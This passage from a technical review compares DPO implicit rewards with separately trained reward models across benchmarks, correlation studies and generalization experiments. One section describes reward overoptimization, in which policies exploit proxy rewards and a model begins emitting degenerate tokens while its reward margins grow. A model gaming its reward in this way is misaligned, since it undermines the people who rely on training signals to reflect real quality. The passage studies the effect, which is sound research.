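Lin and colleagues ran two further experiments, each changing one thing. In the first, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with labels from the same group of annotators. In the second, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but replaced the responses with ones from two versions of Llama-3-8B, labelled by GPT-4. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit model in both experiments, so neither new subject matter nor a new source of responses alone explains its deficit.

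The explicit reward models went through the training data once, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, while the DPO policies went through it twice, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a beta of 0.03. Lin and colleagues chose these settings because they gave the highest validation accuracy on UltraFeedback, which is fair for a comparison on familiar data but less clearly fair on other data. The twelve DPO settings they report for Gemma-7B all scored between 78.1% and 80.5% on familiar data, but could differ from one another by several points on other datasets. The choice of settings could therefore matter for a deficit of only 3 points, although chance is unlikely to explain the deficit because it appeared in all nine combinations.

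### Iterative training with either reward

Lin and colleagues also checked whether the difference affects a model trained on the scores. They trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback. The resulting policy then wrote eight responses to each prompt in a new set, and either its own implicit reward or a separate explicit reward model scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a new preference pair for another round of DPO. The table shows length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

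| Scorer | Before DPO | After DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The implicit reward added 1.0 point to ordinary DPO, and the explicit model added 3.8. The implicit reward was only modestly less accurate on benchmark pairs, but its benefit here was much smaller, perhaps because eight responses from one policy resemble each other more than the responses in a typical test pair do. An explicit model also has its own parameters, so it can correct a mistake that the policy has learned, whereas the implicit reward is computed from the policy that made the mistake. Lin and colleagues tested only one small model in this experiment and did not report the spread across seeds.

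### DPO models on RewardBench

Benchmarks cover many more models than controlled experiments do, but they don't separate the effect of the training method from other differences between models. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in which one response is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug in the other response's code. Lambert and colleagues also ran the models on four older test sets with human labels, which they call Prior Sets. These cover Anthropic's helpfulness data, a small set on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, preferences from Reddit, and summaries.

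| Model | Reward | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | Implicit | 97.5% | 60.5% | 83.9% | 74.1% | 52.8% |
| StableLM-2-12B-Chat | Implicit | 96.6% | 55.5% | 82.6% | 89.4% | 48.4% |
| Starling-RM-34B | Explicit | 96.9% | 57.2% | 88.2% | 88.5% | 71.4% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Explicit | 96.9% | 76.8% | 92.2% | 97.3% | 74.3% |

DPO models can be nearly perfect on easy chat pairs but no better than chance on older human judgments. Among the twenty best open models, the DPO models scored 48% to 56% on these older judgments (the Prior Sets), while the explicit reward models with a scoring layer scored 71% to 75%.

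Differences in training data and starting models, rather than DPO itself, probably explain most of this gap of about 20 points on RewardBench. Some explicit models had trained on the training portions of these same datasets, although the Starling models had not. When Lin and colleagues trained both rewards from the same model on the same UltraFeedback pairs, the explicit model led by only 1.2 points on HH-RLHF and 1.8 on summarization.

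Some evidence favours DPO. *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests whether reward models detect subtle errors and resist the influence of style, covers nearly 40 models and reports that the DPO models outperformed comparable models with a scoring layer. In the Chat Hard section of RewardBench, where many of the rejected responses are well written but answer a slightly different question, the DPO-trained Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 70.2%, well above Starling-RM-34B. Lin and colleagues also found that after training on the Arena dataset, Gemma-2B's implicit reward beat the explicit model on RewardBench by 60.1% to 56.3%, mainly because of its reasoning score. After training on the other two datasets, the explicit model led by 6 to 7 points.

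### Scoring without the right reference model

Developers do not always release the reference model or say which one they used. When they do not, Lambert and colleagues suggest comparing the policy's probabilities alone, as in ranking accuracy.

They compared scoring with and without a reference model on fourteen DPO models. Without the reference, accuracy fell by 4.5 to 18 points, leaving all fourteen models between 59% and 67%. Safety scores fell most, by 49 points for one model, while reasoning scores rose slightly or stayed about the same for most. These figures may still overstate the accuracy of scoring without a reference, because the chosen responses in RewardBench are generally no longer than the rejected ones. Summed log probabilities penalize longer responses, which lowered ranking accuracy in Chen and colleagues' study.

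When Lambert and colleagues replaced the true reference model with a similar one, accuracy fell to about chance level, which was worse than using no reference at all. With the wrong reference, the score reflects every difference between two separately trained models, not just the effect of preference training.

An undocumented reference model could also distort published results without anyone noticing. The Qwen1.5 chat models scored only 54% to 62% on ordinary chat pairs, where most leading DPO models exceeded 90%. Removing the reference raised their chat scores by 25 to 36 points, but lowered the chat score of every other model compared. Qwen's developers said only that they had used DPO, so a wrongly guessed reference could plausibly explain the low chat scores. However, removing the reference also lowered the Qwen models' scores on Chat Hard and safety by 27 to 31 points, which a simple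 mismatch does not explain.

### Newer benchmarks

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by requiring models to identify the one correct response among four, so guessing scores 25% in most sections. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. The benchmark tests correctness because Malik and colleagues consider pairwise preferences too subjective to serve as targets. The leading entry, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1%. The top models are either explicit reward models or language models prompted to act as judges.

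Correctness is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for human preference. Across 17 explicit reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.89 with agreement with human votes from Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for three other benchmarks that mostly test correctness. Malik and colleagues chose models with a wide range of scores, which raises all these correlations.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, May 2026) tests whether a reward responds to what a particular user wants. Language models wrote four responses to each of 1,097 requests, in styles that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model then wrote a new prompt for which that response was the most suitable of the four. For example, a terse, formal response about armed robbery belongs to a prompt from someone drafting legal documents, while a long, casual one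 belongs to a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers.

| Model | Reward | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Guessing | – | 50.0% | 25.0% |

The two Tulu models share a backbone, so the 7-point difference between them is a better comparison of the two kinds of reward than the 15-point difference between the Skywork model and the DPO policy. Zephyr-7B-Beta, the other DPO model that Zhou and Li tested, scored slightly lower than the Tulu DPO model, at 54.5%.

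These low scores on RMGAP are informative because each of the four responses is the right answer to one of the four prompts. A scorer that ignored the prompt and always ranked the responses in the same order would get exactly half of the pairs right, whether it favoured long, formal or well-argued text. General quality and length can raise accuracy on ordinary preference data but not on RMGAP, so the implicit reward's 5 points above chance are its entire gain from matching the response to the prompt.

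RMGAP does not contain preference judgments in the usual sense. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, other language models checked that the two matched, and people inspected a fifth of the data. Real users might be happy with more than one of the four responses. Both DPO models are also old by 2026 standards, and the implicit reward of a recent policy might score differently.

### From order to strength

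Accuracy treats narrow and overwhelming preferences alike. On the most ambitious reading of the implicit reward, a larger margin between two responses should also mean a stronger preference. RewardBench 2 tests a simple version of this for explicit reward models, using questions that have several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model does well if its scores differ more between right and wrong answers than among the right answers.

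The best evidence on implicit rewards comes from Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. They used UltraFeedback, in which language models had given each response a numerical score. They measured the strength of each preference by the score gap, which is the difference between the two responses' scores. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO, using six random seeds, and compared its reward margins with the score gaps on held-out pairs. No person rated the responses, so this comparison measures agreement with language models about preference strength.

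Their own method uses labels that compare two preferences. An annotator who sees that A is better than B and C is better than D also states which difference is larger. Such a judgment may be easier to make consistently than a rating from 1 to 10. Training then uses the weaker pair's margin as a target for the stronger pair to exceed:

loss = −log σ(margin of the stronger pair − margin of the weaker pair)

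The method treats the weaker margin as a constant during each update, because otherwise the policy could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. It also limits this margin to a set range, because unbounded margins made training unstable.

Chittepu and colleagues first derived these labels from the UltraFeedback scores and selected comparisons in two ways. Equal sampling matches every pair with two weaker ones, so each preference is the stronger one equally often. Random sampling draws two pairs at random, so a strong preference is more often the stronger of the two. In the table, the Pearson correlation measures how closely margins and score gaps follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation measures how similarly they rank the pairs.

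| Training method | Reward accuracy | Pearson | Spearman | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | 0.30 | – |
| DPO with score gaps as required margins | 71.9% | 0.34 | 0.35 | 61.3% |
| Comparisons of preferences, equal sampling | 80.0% | 0.24 | 0.37 | 57.8% |
| Comparisons of preferences, random sampling | 71.1% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 62.4% |

Plain DPO orders most pairs correctly, but its margins are only weakly related to the score gaps. Equal sampling raised accuracy by 9 points, but the Pearson correlation fell, so a model can order more pairs correctly even as its margins become a worse measure of preference strength.

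The Spearman correlation rose at the same time, which suggests that the margins ranked the pairs better but their scale was distorted. For example, if four pairs have score gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and margins of 1, 2, 3 and 30, the Spearman correlation is 1 but the Pearson correlation is 0.81. Such margins would still work for sorting pairs from weak to strong, but using the Bradley–Terry model to convert them into predicted percentages of raters who prefer a response would give badly wrong answers.

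The accuracy gain from equal sampling came from pairs with small score gaps, while accuracy fell somewhat on pairs with large ones. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that equal sampling overfits to noisy weak preferences. But fitting noise can't explain the gain, because it wouldn't improve accuracy on held-out pairs. The labels on close pairs must follow some regular pattern, which could be a real difference in quality or a consistent bias in the language models that gave the scores. Little of the gain carried over to RewardBench, where equal sampling improved the overall score by only 1.3 points over plain DPO and lowered the reasoning score from 75.9% to 69.8%.

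The win rates also favour random sampling, whose accuracy is no better than plain DPO's. The judge was UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, and its judgments matched GPT-4.1-mini's on only 69% of 512 prompts. Results on AlpacaEval 2 were similar, with length-controlled win rates of 14.2% for random sampling, 12.3% for equal sampling and 11.7% for plain DPO, although the last two are within each other's margin of error.

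### How the order of the pairs lowers the correlation

The correlation of about 0.30 for plain DPO partly reflects how Chittepu and colleagues arranged the data. They always subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's, so the score gap is never negative, which restricts its range. The correlation therefore measures only whether larger score gaps go with larger reward margins, not whether the reward is higher for the better response.

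Putting the two responses in random order restores the full range. Reversing a pair changes the sign of both its margin and its score gap, so both averages become zero, and the correlation becomes

(r × s₁ × s₂ + m₁ × m₂) / √((s₁² + m₁²) × (s₂² + m₂²))

where r is the original correlation, m₁ and s₁ are the original mean and standard deviation of the margin, and m₂ and s₂ are those of the score gap.

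Suppose the margin has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 1. If it is normally distributed, it is positive for 71% of pairs, which matches the accuracy of plain DPO. Suppose also that the score gap has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. With r at 0.30, the numerator is 0.45 + 1.10 = 1.55 and the denominator is √(1.30 × 6.25) = 2.85. The correlation is therefore about 0.54, even though the rewards are unchanged.

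Most of the 0.54 comes from getting the order right, since the same calculation would still give 0.39 if the original correlation were zero and margins carried no information about strength. The 0.30 is the better guide for someone who already knows which response is preferred and wants to know by how much, for example to give strong preferences more weight in training. The 0.54 is closer to the relevant figure for someone scoring unlabelled responses, who needs both order and strength.

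The arrangement can reverse a comparison between methods. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to a mean margin of 0.84 standard deviations. Under the same assumptions, random ordering would raise the Pearson correlation for equal sampling from 0.24 to 0.63, above plain DPO's 0.54. A bell curve is a doubtful assumption for margins on a distorted scale, so the exact figure is unreliable. Still, the fall in the published correlation does not by itself show that the reward became a worse measure overall.

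Small datasets seem to make the implicit reward worse at capturing the strength of preferences than at capturing their order. When Chittepu and colleagues trained plain DPO on 5,000 pairs, accuracy fell from 71% to 63% and the Pearson correlation fell from 0.29 to 0.12. In this experiment GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences directly, and random sampling raised the correlation only to 0.14.

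## Comparing implicit rewards with the scores of separately trained reward models

A DPO policy's implicit reward and an explicit reward model can be equally accurate on preference pairs and still rank the responses in many of those pairs differently. Testing convergent validity, or whether the two measure the same thing, therefore requires comparing their scores with each other, not only with the labels.

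### Equal accuracy with different errors

Suppose an implicit reward and an explicit reward model each rank 70 of 100 pairs correctly. How often they agree depends on whether they go wrong on the same pairs:

| Errors | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same pair | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% |
| Independent | 49 | 42 | 9 | 58% |
| Always on the same pairs | 70 | 0 | 30 | 100% |

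In the first row, the two scores agree less often than two coin flips would, although each is more accurate than chance. If their errors are independent, they agree only 8 percentage points more often than coin flips. Lin and colleagues found accuracies of about 77% for both kinds of reward on familiar data, so the two could agree on anywhere from 53% of pairs to nearly all of them. The two Tulu models that Zhou and Li tested had accuracies of 55% and 63%, so they could agree on anywhere from 18% to 93% of pairs.

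Shared errors are also ambiguous, because they can come from bad labels or from a bias common to both scores. If a hurried rater picked the worse answer, two good scores will both disagree with the label, and the pair will count as a mistake for each. Collecting new judgments on the pairs where both scores disagree with the label would help to separate the two causes.

### Pair-by-pair comparisons

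Few studies correlate the two scores on individual responses or pairs. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Less is More*, a paper on selecting better training data. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on 2,000 randomly chosen pairs and used it to calculate implicit reward margins for the whole dataset. They then calculated explicit margins for the same pairs with a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. They describe the correlation on UltraFeedback as "notably weak". Some pairs with large positive implicit margins had strongly negative explicit ones, and vice versa. The pattern held on all four datasets they plotted, but they give scatter plots without coefficients, so the exact strength of the correlation is unknown.

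Implicit margins from a 1B and a 3B Llama model, by contrast, agreed strongly. When similar methods agree with each other but not with a different one, Campbell and Fiske would suspect that the agreement comes from the method of measurement. We can't tell from this comparison, because the explicit model was also larger and was trained on other preference data. Always putting the chosen response first also lowers the correlation, as it did for preference strength. If two scores are each 70% accurate, and their margins are normally distributed and uncorrelated when the chosen response is always first, putting the responses in random order would raise the correlation to about 0.22.

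Deng and colleagues trained new policies on the 2,000 pairs with the largest margins under each score and had GPT-4 judge the results. Neither score's selection did better on both datasets. On Reddit summaries, the explicit model's selection gave a win rate of 66% and the implicit reward's gave 31%. On Anthropic's dialogues, the implicit reward's selection did better, by 92% to 82%.

Explicit reward models can also disagree with each other. Deng and colleagues used one to pick the two responses to each prompt with the largest score gap, but many of these pairs were ambiguous under another model with a similar RewardBench score. Some of this disagreement is a selection effect. The largest gap under any scorer tends to be an overestimate, so a second scorer will usually give a smaller gap even if it is no more accurate.

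A fairer comparison trains both rewards on the same data. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) did this with Reddit summaries, presented in the same order. The implicit reward had lower validation accuracy than the separately trained reward model at three model sizes and with four random seeds. These accuracies don't show how much the two rewards agree, although rewards trained this way would be ideal for measuring that.

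Even then, the two kinds of reward may make different errors, because the implicit reward may memorise more noise. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) trained both kinds with Pythia-1.4B on Anthropic's dialogues with randomly assigned preference labels. On clean validation pairs, the explicit model's loss stayed near the level of guessing, while the implicit reward's loss rose. A loss above that level means that a model's predictions are confident but often wrong. The paper attributes the difference to the size of the output layer, since an explicit model has one weight per entry of the hidden representation and a language model has one for every combination of entry and vocabulary token. That can't be the full explanation if training also changes the rest of the network, because the explicit model then has more than a billion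 other parameters that can memorise labels.

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) ranks training pairs by the absolute explicit margin minus the absolute implicit margin, on the idea that a large difference marks a preference the policy has not yet learned. But taking absolute values hides disagreements about which response is better. An explicit margin of 3 and an implicit margin of −3 give a difference of zero, just as two margins of 3 would. The experiments use SimPO's reward instead of DPO's because DPO's is zero for every response before training starts.

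### PoEM and the overlap between scores

More precise figures come from a method built for another purpose. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, try to predict the policy that reinforcement learning would produce on a new reward, without running it. They start with several policies trained from one reference model on different rewards, and combine their log ratios:

log π_new(y) = log ref(y) + sum over policies of weight × log(π_k(y) / ref(y)) + constant

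Each log ratio is a policy's implicit reward divided by beta. If every policy is optimal for its reward and the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, the formula gives the exact optimum. Suppose the reference model gives a word a probability of 10%, one policy gives it 20% and another 40%. With weights of 0.5, the combined value is 10% × √2 × √4, or about 28%, before rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1.

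Hamidieh and colleagues find the weights by scoring a small set of responses with the new reward, subtracting each prompt's average, and regressing the scores on the policies' log ratios. They define coverage as the share of variation that this regression explains on held-out prompts. It measures how well a set of implicit rewards can reproduce an explicit one.

They trained ten policies from Qwen3-0.6B by reinforcement learning, each on a different public reward model, and held out each policy and its reward model in turn. The other nine reward models' scores explained a median of 50% of the variation in the held-out model's scores, while the other nine policies' log ratios explained 88% of the variation in the held-out policy's log ratio. The implicit rewards therefore agreed with each other much more than the explicit rewards used to train the policies did. Yet the log ratios explained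 less than 30% of the variation in any held-out reward model's scores, measured by a version of coverage that first removes average differences between the policies that wrote the responses. For another set of four highly ranked reward models, the log ratios explained less than 12%, which corresponds to a correlation below 0.35.

This resembles the pattern in *Less is More*, and the method may be responsible here too. All the log ratios subtract the same reference probabilities and are summed over tokens, so response length can affect all of them. The figures understate how well a policy tracks the reward it was trained on, because they come from policies trained on other rewards.

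The agreement between explicit reward models suggests how much agreement to expect from an implicit reward. Five smaller Skywork reward models were trained on the same preference data as the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, and the best of them explained 84% of the variation in its scores, a correlation of about 0.92. The best of nine models from other groups explained 43%, a correlation of about 0.66. An implicit reward that correlated 0.6 with an explicit model trained on other data would therefore agree with it about as well as another explicit model would.

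### How well PoEM predicts training

Hamidieh and colleagues combined rewards on which they had already trained policies, then compared PoEM's predictions with policies trained on the combined reward. With reward models, PoEM achieved 78% to 108% of the gain from reinforcement learning. With simple programmed rewards, such as readability or vocabulary diversity, it achieved 83% to 100% after they adjusted the strength of the combination.

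Two policies can earn the same reward with quite different text, so they also measured the KL divergence from the trained policy to the prediction. In this table, 0 means a perfect match and 1 means the prediction is as far from the trained policy as the reference model is.

| Policies combined | Median relative distance | Closer than the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on 20 programmed rewards | 0.24 | 32 of 32 |
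| DPO on the same 20 rewards | 1.05 | 13 of 32 |
| Reinforcement learning on four reward models | 0.29 | 8 of 8 |
| Reinforcement learning on helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.58 | 3 of 3 |

The DPO policies are the exception, since combining them reproduces the reward but usually not the text. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that training on fixed responses may be the cause. That would fit the earlier result that DPO's loss does not determine how a policy distributes probability over responses outside the training data.

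The effect of training on a new reward is harder to predict. PoEM still did very well when it combined policies trained on the five smaller Skywork reward models to predict the policy trained on the 8-billion-parameter one. It matched the gain in reward, and on 325 of 347 prompts it came closer to the trained policy than a second training run did. When it instead combined policies trained on nine reward models from other groups, it achieved 60% of the gain and was only slightly closer to the trained policy than the reference model was.

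Predictions fail more often when coverage is poor. Hamidieh and colleagues held out each of 50 policies in turn and counted a prediction as failed if it achieved less than half of the gain and was no closer than the reference model. Predictions failed in 3 of 23 cases with good coverage, all involving DPO policies, and in 15 of 27 cases with poor coverage. A coverage check can still miss a rare response that exploits a flaw in the new reward, because that response may not be among the few used to set the weights.

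The four highly ranked reward models show the opposite problem. Coverage was below 12%, yet PoEM achieved 56% to 83% of the gain. A weak correlation can have a large effect once a policy shifts towards high-scoring text. If rewards and log ratios are normally distributed, applying a log ratio to the reference model changes the average reward by

correlation × (standard deviation of the reward) × (standard deviation of the log ratio)

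If the implicit and explicit rewards have a correlation of 0.3 and the log ratio has a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average explicit reward rises by 0.9 standard deviations. A model can therefore shift towards responses that an explicit reward model scores highly, even though its implicit reward ranks individual responses quite differently.

### Biases inherited from the starting model

The two kinds of reward can also agree for reasons other than human preference, such as starting from the same language model. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had ten leading explicit reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer. The language model each one started from accounted for over a quarter of the variance in how much their rankings differed.

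Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, followed this up by testing words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", or with communion, such as "love" and "friends". They used 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for prompts about the worst thing ever. However, even the Llama models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-ranked words, by 3.7 to 2.3 on average. The Gemma models had five communion words and no agency words.

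Christian and colleagues then built an implicit reward from the language models. They treated Llama as if preference training had produced it from Gemma, so a word's reward depends on the log of the ratio of its probability under Llama to its probability under Gemma. This gave extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would write, so they multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. For example, a word with a probability of 40% under Llama and 1% under Gemma has a log ratio of 3.7 and a weighted score of 0.76. A junk token with probabilities of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹² has a log ratio of 9.2 but a weighted score close to zero.

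Both methods showed the same difference. For the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally widened with model size.

Christian and colleagues also trained explicit reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same data. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and stabilised about a third of the way through. Other runs needed roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the gap. Some published reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training includes a term that preserves the original model's ability to generate text.

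This agreement is very weak evidence of convergent validity because the two scores have a common cause. The explicit reward models started from the same model families that supply the log ratios, and no single set of preference labels produced the difference between Llama and Gemma. It clearly shows that two rewards can agree because they come from the same model families.

The result may not carry over to DPO. A DPO policy and its reference model normally come from the same starting model, so subtracting the reference log probability should remove much of the inherited preference for "Freedom" or "Love". An explicit reward model has no such subtraction. The implicit reward and the explicit reward model could therefore disagree on these words, but the study did not include a DPO-trained policy that could test this.

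### Agreement through shared style

Familiar writing styles are another possible common cause. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether five explicit reward models give higher scores to text that is likely under particular language models. They took 4,800 responses to real users' prompts and calculated each response's log probability per byte under ten models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They then subtracted the median for the other nine models from each figure. The result is high when a response is much more likely under one model than under most of the others, so it does not simply pick out common text.

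The rank correlations with reward were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value for every reward model. Each reward model also had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the styles of individual language models. Squaring these correlations suggests that one model's style can account for 4% to 16% of the variation in reward ranks.

An implicit reward is built from a language model's probabilities, so it could easily respond to the same styles. If two scores have nothing in common except a style, their expected correlation is the product of their correlations with it. If each correlated 0.3 with the style, they would correlate 0.09 with each other. But if the implicit reward correlated 0.8 with the style and the explicit reward correlated 0.4, the two would correlate 0.32 even if neither measured quality, which is comparable to the overlap in the PoEM experiments.

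Response length can also make an implicit reward appear to agree with an explicit reward model, and the size of this effect depends on which explicit model is used. On RewardBench 2, response length had a rank correlation of 0.61 with rewards from an older DeBERTa-based model and 0.27 with those from a leading Skywork model. A reward that only counted words would therefore appear to agree fairly well with the first model and much less with the second.

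These correlations pool responses to different prompts, but neither kind of reward is reliably comparable across prompts. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 responses to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length had an average absolute value of only 0.10 across the five models. The figures come from different data, so they aren't strictly comparable, but agreement between rewards is easier to interpret when researchers calculate it within prompts.

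### Overoptimization in direct methods

A score may work well on ordinary responses but fail on those a policy learns to write during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced a way to measure this. One "gold-standard" reward model stands in for human raters and labels the data used to train a second reward model, the proxy. As a policy optimizes the proxy's score, the gold score shows whether the responses are really improving, since optimizing the proxy too far can make them worse.

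DPO has no separate proxy reward model, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found similar behaviour in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC, using seven values of beta. They used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward model. As the policies moved further from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell. When the constraint on drift was loose, win rates often peaked after a quarter of the training data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and IPO was less prone to this decline than DPO or SLiC.

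The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to gold scores also described these win rates:

quality = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, and a and b are fitted constants. For example, if a = 2 and b = 1, quality peaks at a divergence of 7.4 nats and returns to its starting level at 55 nats.

The implicit reward doesn't reflect this decline. As the derivation of DPO showed, the average reward of a policy's own responses is beta times its KL divergence from the reference model. If the policy keeps drifting from the reference model after its win rate has peaked, its responses get worse on average while their average implicit reward goes up. Reward accuracy on preference pairs doesn't help much either, because Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship between it and win rate among models of the same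 size.

Later work has used a reward model as the standard. For example, Chittepu and colleagues used UltraRM. Their policies were trained on the same dataset as UltraRM, so UltraRM may have failed to detect flaws that came from that dataset.

Deng and colleagues describe an extreme case of overoptimization in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which they trained with a beta of 0.01 on pairs that already had large margins. The log probability of chosen responses fell from −400 to −1,400 and that of rejected ones from −600 to −4,600, which implies rewards of −10 and −40. The margin of 30 corresponds to near-certainty that raters would pick the chosen response. But the model had begun to mix repeated and chaotic tokens into some answers, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped by more than 10 points. Lowering the learning rate or stopping after one pass through the data prevented these problems.

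## Experiments that change wording, length and subject matter

Accuracy on ordinary preference pairs can't show whether a reward responds to quality, wording or length. Razin and colleagues ran the most useful experiments for telling these three apart. They trained implicit and explicit rewards from the same language models, on the same preference pairs and with the same loss, then changed the wording or subject of the test responses.

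### How one training step affects other responses

Their theory starts with a single update on a single pair and asks what it does to the reward of some other response. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assume that training leaves the model's hidden representations of text alone. Only the last layer changes, which is the scoring layer in an explicit reward model and the lists of numbers for the vocabulary tokens in a language model. For the explicit reward, this gives

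change in reward = step size × h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

where h is the hidden representation of a prompt together with a response. The tokens themselves do not appear in the formula. If the model represents a new response much as it represents the chosen one, its reward rises, even if the two have no words in common.

The change in the implicit reward is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new response with a token in a training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the texts before the two tokens by a weight, and the terms for the rejected response count negatively. The weight is

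(1 if the tokens match, otherwise 0) − p − q + overlap

Here p is the probability of the new token in the training token's place, q is the probability of the training token in the new token's place, and the overlap measures how similar the model's predictions are at the two points. The weight is always positive when the tokens match, and it tends to be negative when they differ but each would fit well in the other's place, as synonyms do. An update can therefore lower the implicit reward of a paraphrase of the chosen response.

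In an invented example, a model answers a question with one of four words, and a rater prefers "yes" to "no". For the explicit reward, the representations are (2, 1) for "yes", (1.5, 2) for "certainly", (−2, 1) for "no" and (−1.5, 2) for "nope", and the step size is 0.1. For the implicit reward, the update raises the raw score of "yes" by 1 and lowers that of "no" by 1, and beta is 0.1.

| Answer | Change in explicit reward | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
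|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (chosen) | +0.8 | 60% | 84% | 0.03 |
| Certainly | +0.6 | 20% | 10% | −0.07 |
| No (rejected) | −0.8 | 15% | 3% | −0.17 |
| Nope | −0.6 | 5% | 3% | −0.07 |

The explicit reward rises for "certainly" and falls for "nope", although neither word was in the training pair. The implicit reward falls equally for both, because raising the probability of "yes" lowers the probability of each by the same proportion. It therefore distinguishes agreement from disagreement only when they are expressed in words used in training.

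Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their theorem assumes fixed hidden representations, single-token training responses, and training data that both the implicit and explicit reward models can fit perfectly. Under gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%, however good the representations are, because every such pair is a tie and a tie counts as half correct. If the widest-margin boundary between chosen and rejected training responses ranks one of these pairs correctly, the explicit model eventually will too.

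These assumptions are far from ordinary training, which also changes the hidden representations and in which almost every token in a long English response will have occurred somewhere in the training data. The theorem also requires new responses, not just new prompts. An earlier proof by Shawn Im and Yixuan Li, which Razin and colleagues discuss, shows that implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts when the responses stay the same.

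### Agreement in unfamiliar words

The clearest test of the theory used questions about whether a language model agrees with statements from a personality questionnaire. Razin and colleagues wrote four chosen responses that express agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones that express disagreement, such as "My judgement: never". They trained both kinds of reward on 80 prompts, starting from each of four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and this time letting all the parameters change. They then tested the rewards on new phrases with the same meanings.

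| Responses | Prompts | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and new | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 2.2% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | New | 1.9% | 100% |

With an accuracy of 2%, the implicit reward separated agreement from disagreement almost perfectly but put them in the wrong order, so reversing its sign would have made it 98% accurate. If it had learned nothing, its accuracy would have been about 50%. Other learning rates and values of beta gave similar results.

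The theorem predicts ties, so something else must have caused the reversal, possibly the wording of the paraphrases. Two of the four rejected training responses begin with "My", and none of the chosen ones do, so training should make "My" less likely as an opening word. Both paraphrases of agreement begin with "My response would be", while both paraphrases of disagreement begin with "I lean toward", and no training response starts with "I". The opening word alone could have pushed the reward in the wrong direction on every test pair. This would still clearly show the reward depending on tokens instead of meaning, but other paraphrases might have produced a much milder failure.

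The explicit model's perfect score is probably due in large part to the models it started from. Before any reward training, the paraphrases' representations already fell on the correct side of the boundary in every case for the instruction-tuned models and in about 97% of cases for the base models. An explicit reward might do less well on a quality that the starting model represents poorly.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

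For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained both rewards on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, starting from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each. GPT-4.1 then paraphrased 200 held-out pairs and translated them into French and Spanish. In a manual check, 39 of 40 paraphrases had kept their meaning. Three further test sets covered mathematics and code.

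| Test set | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 64.6% | 75.2% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 57.9% | 68.7% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 61.6% | 64.5% |
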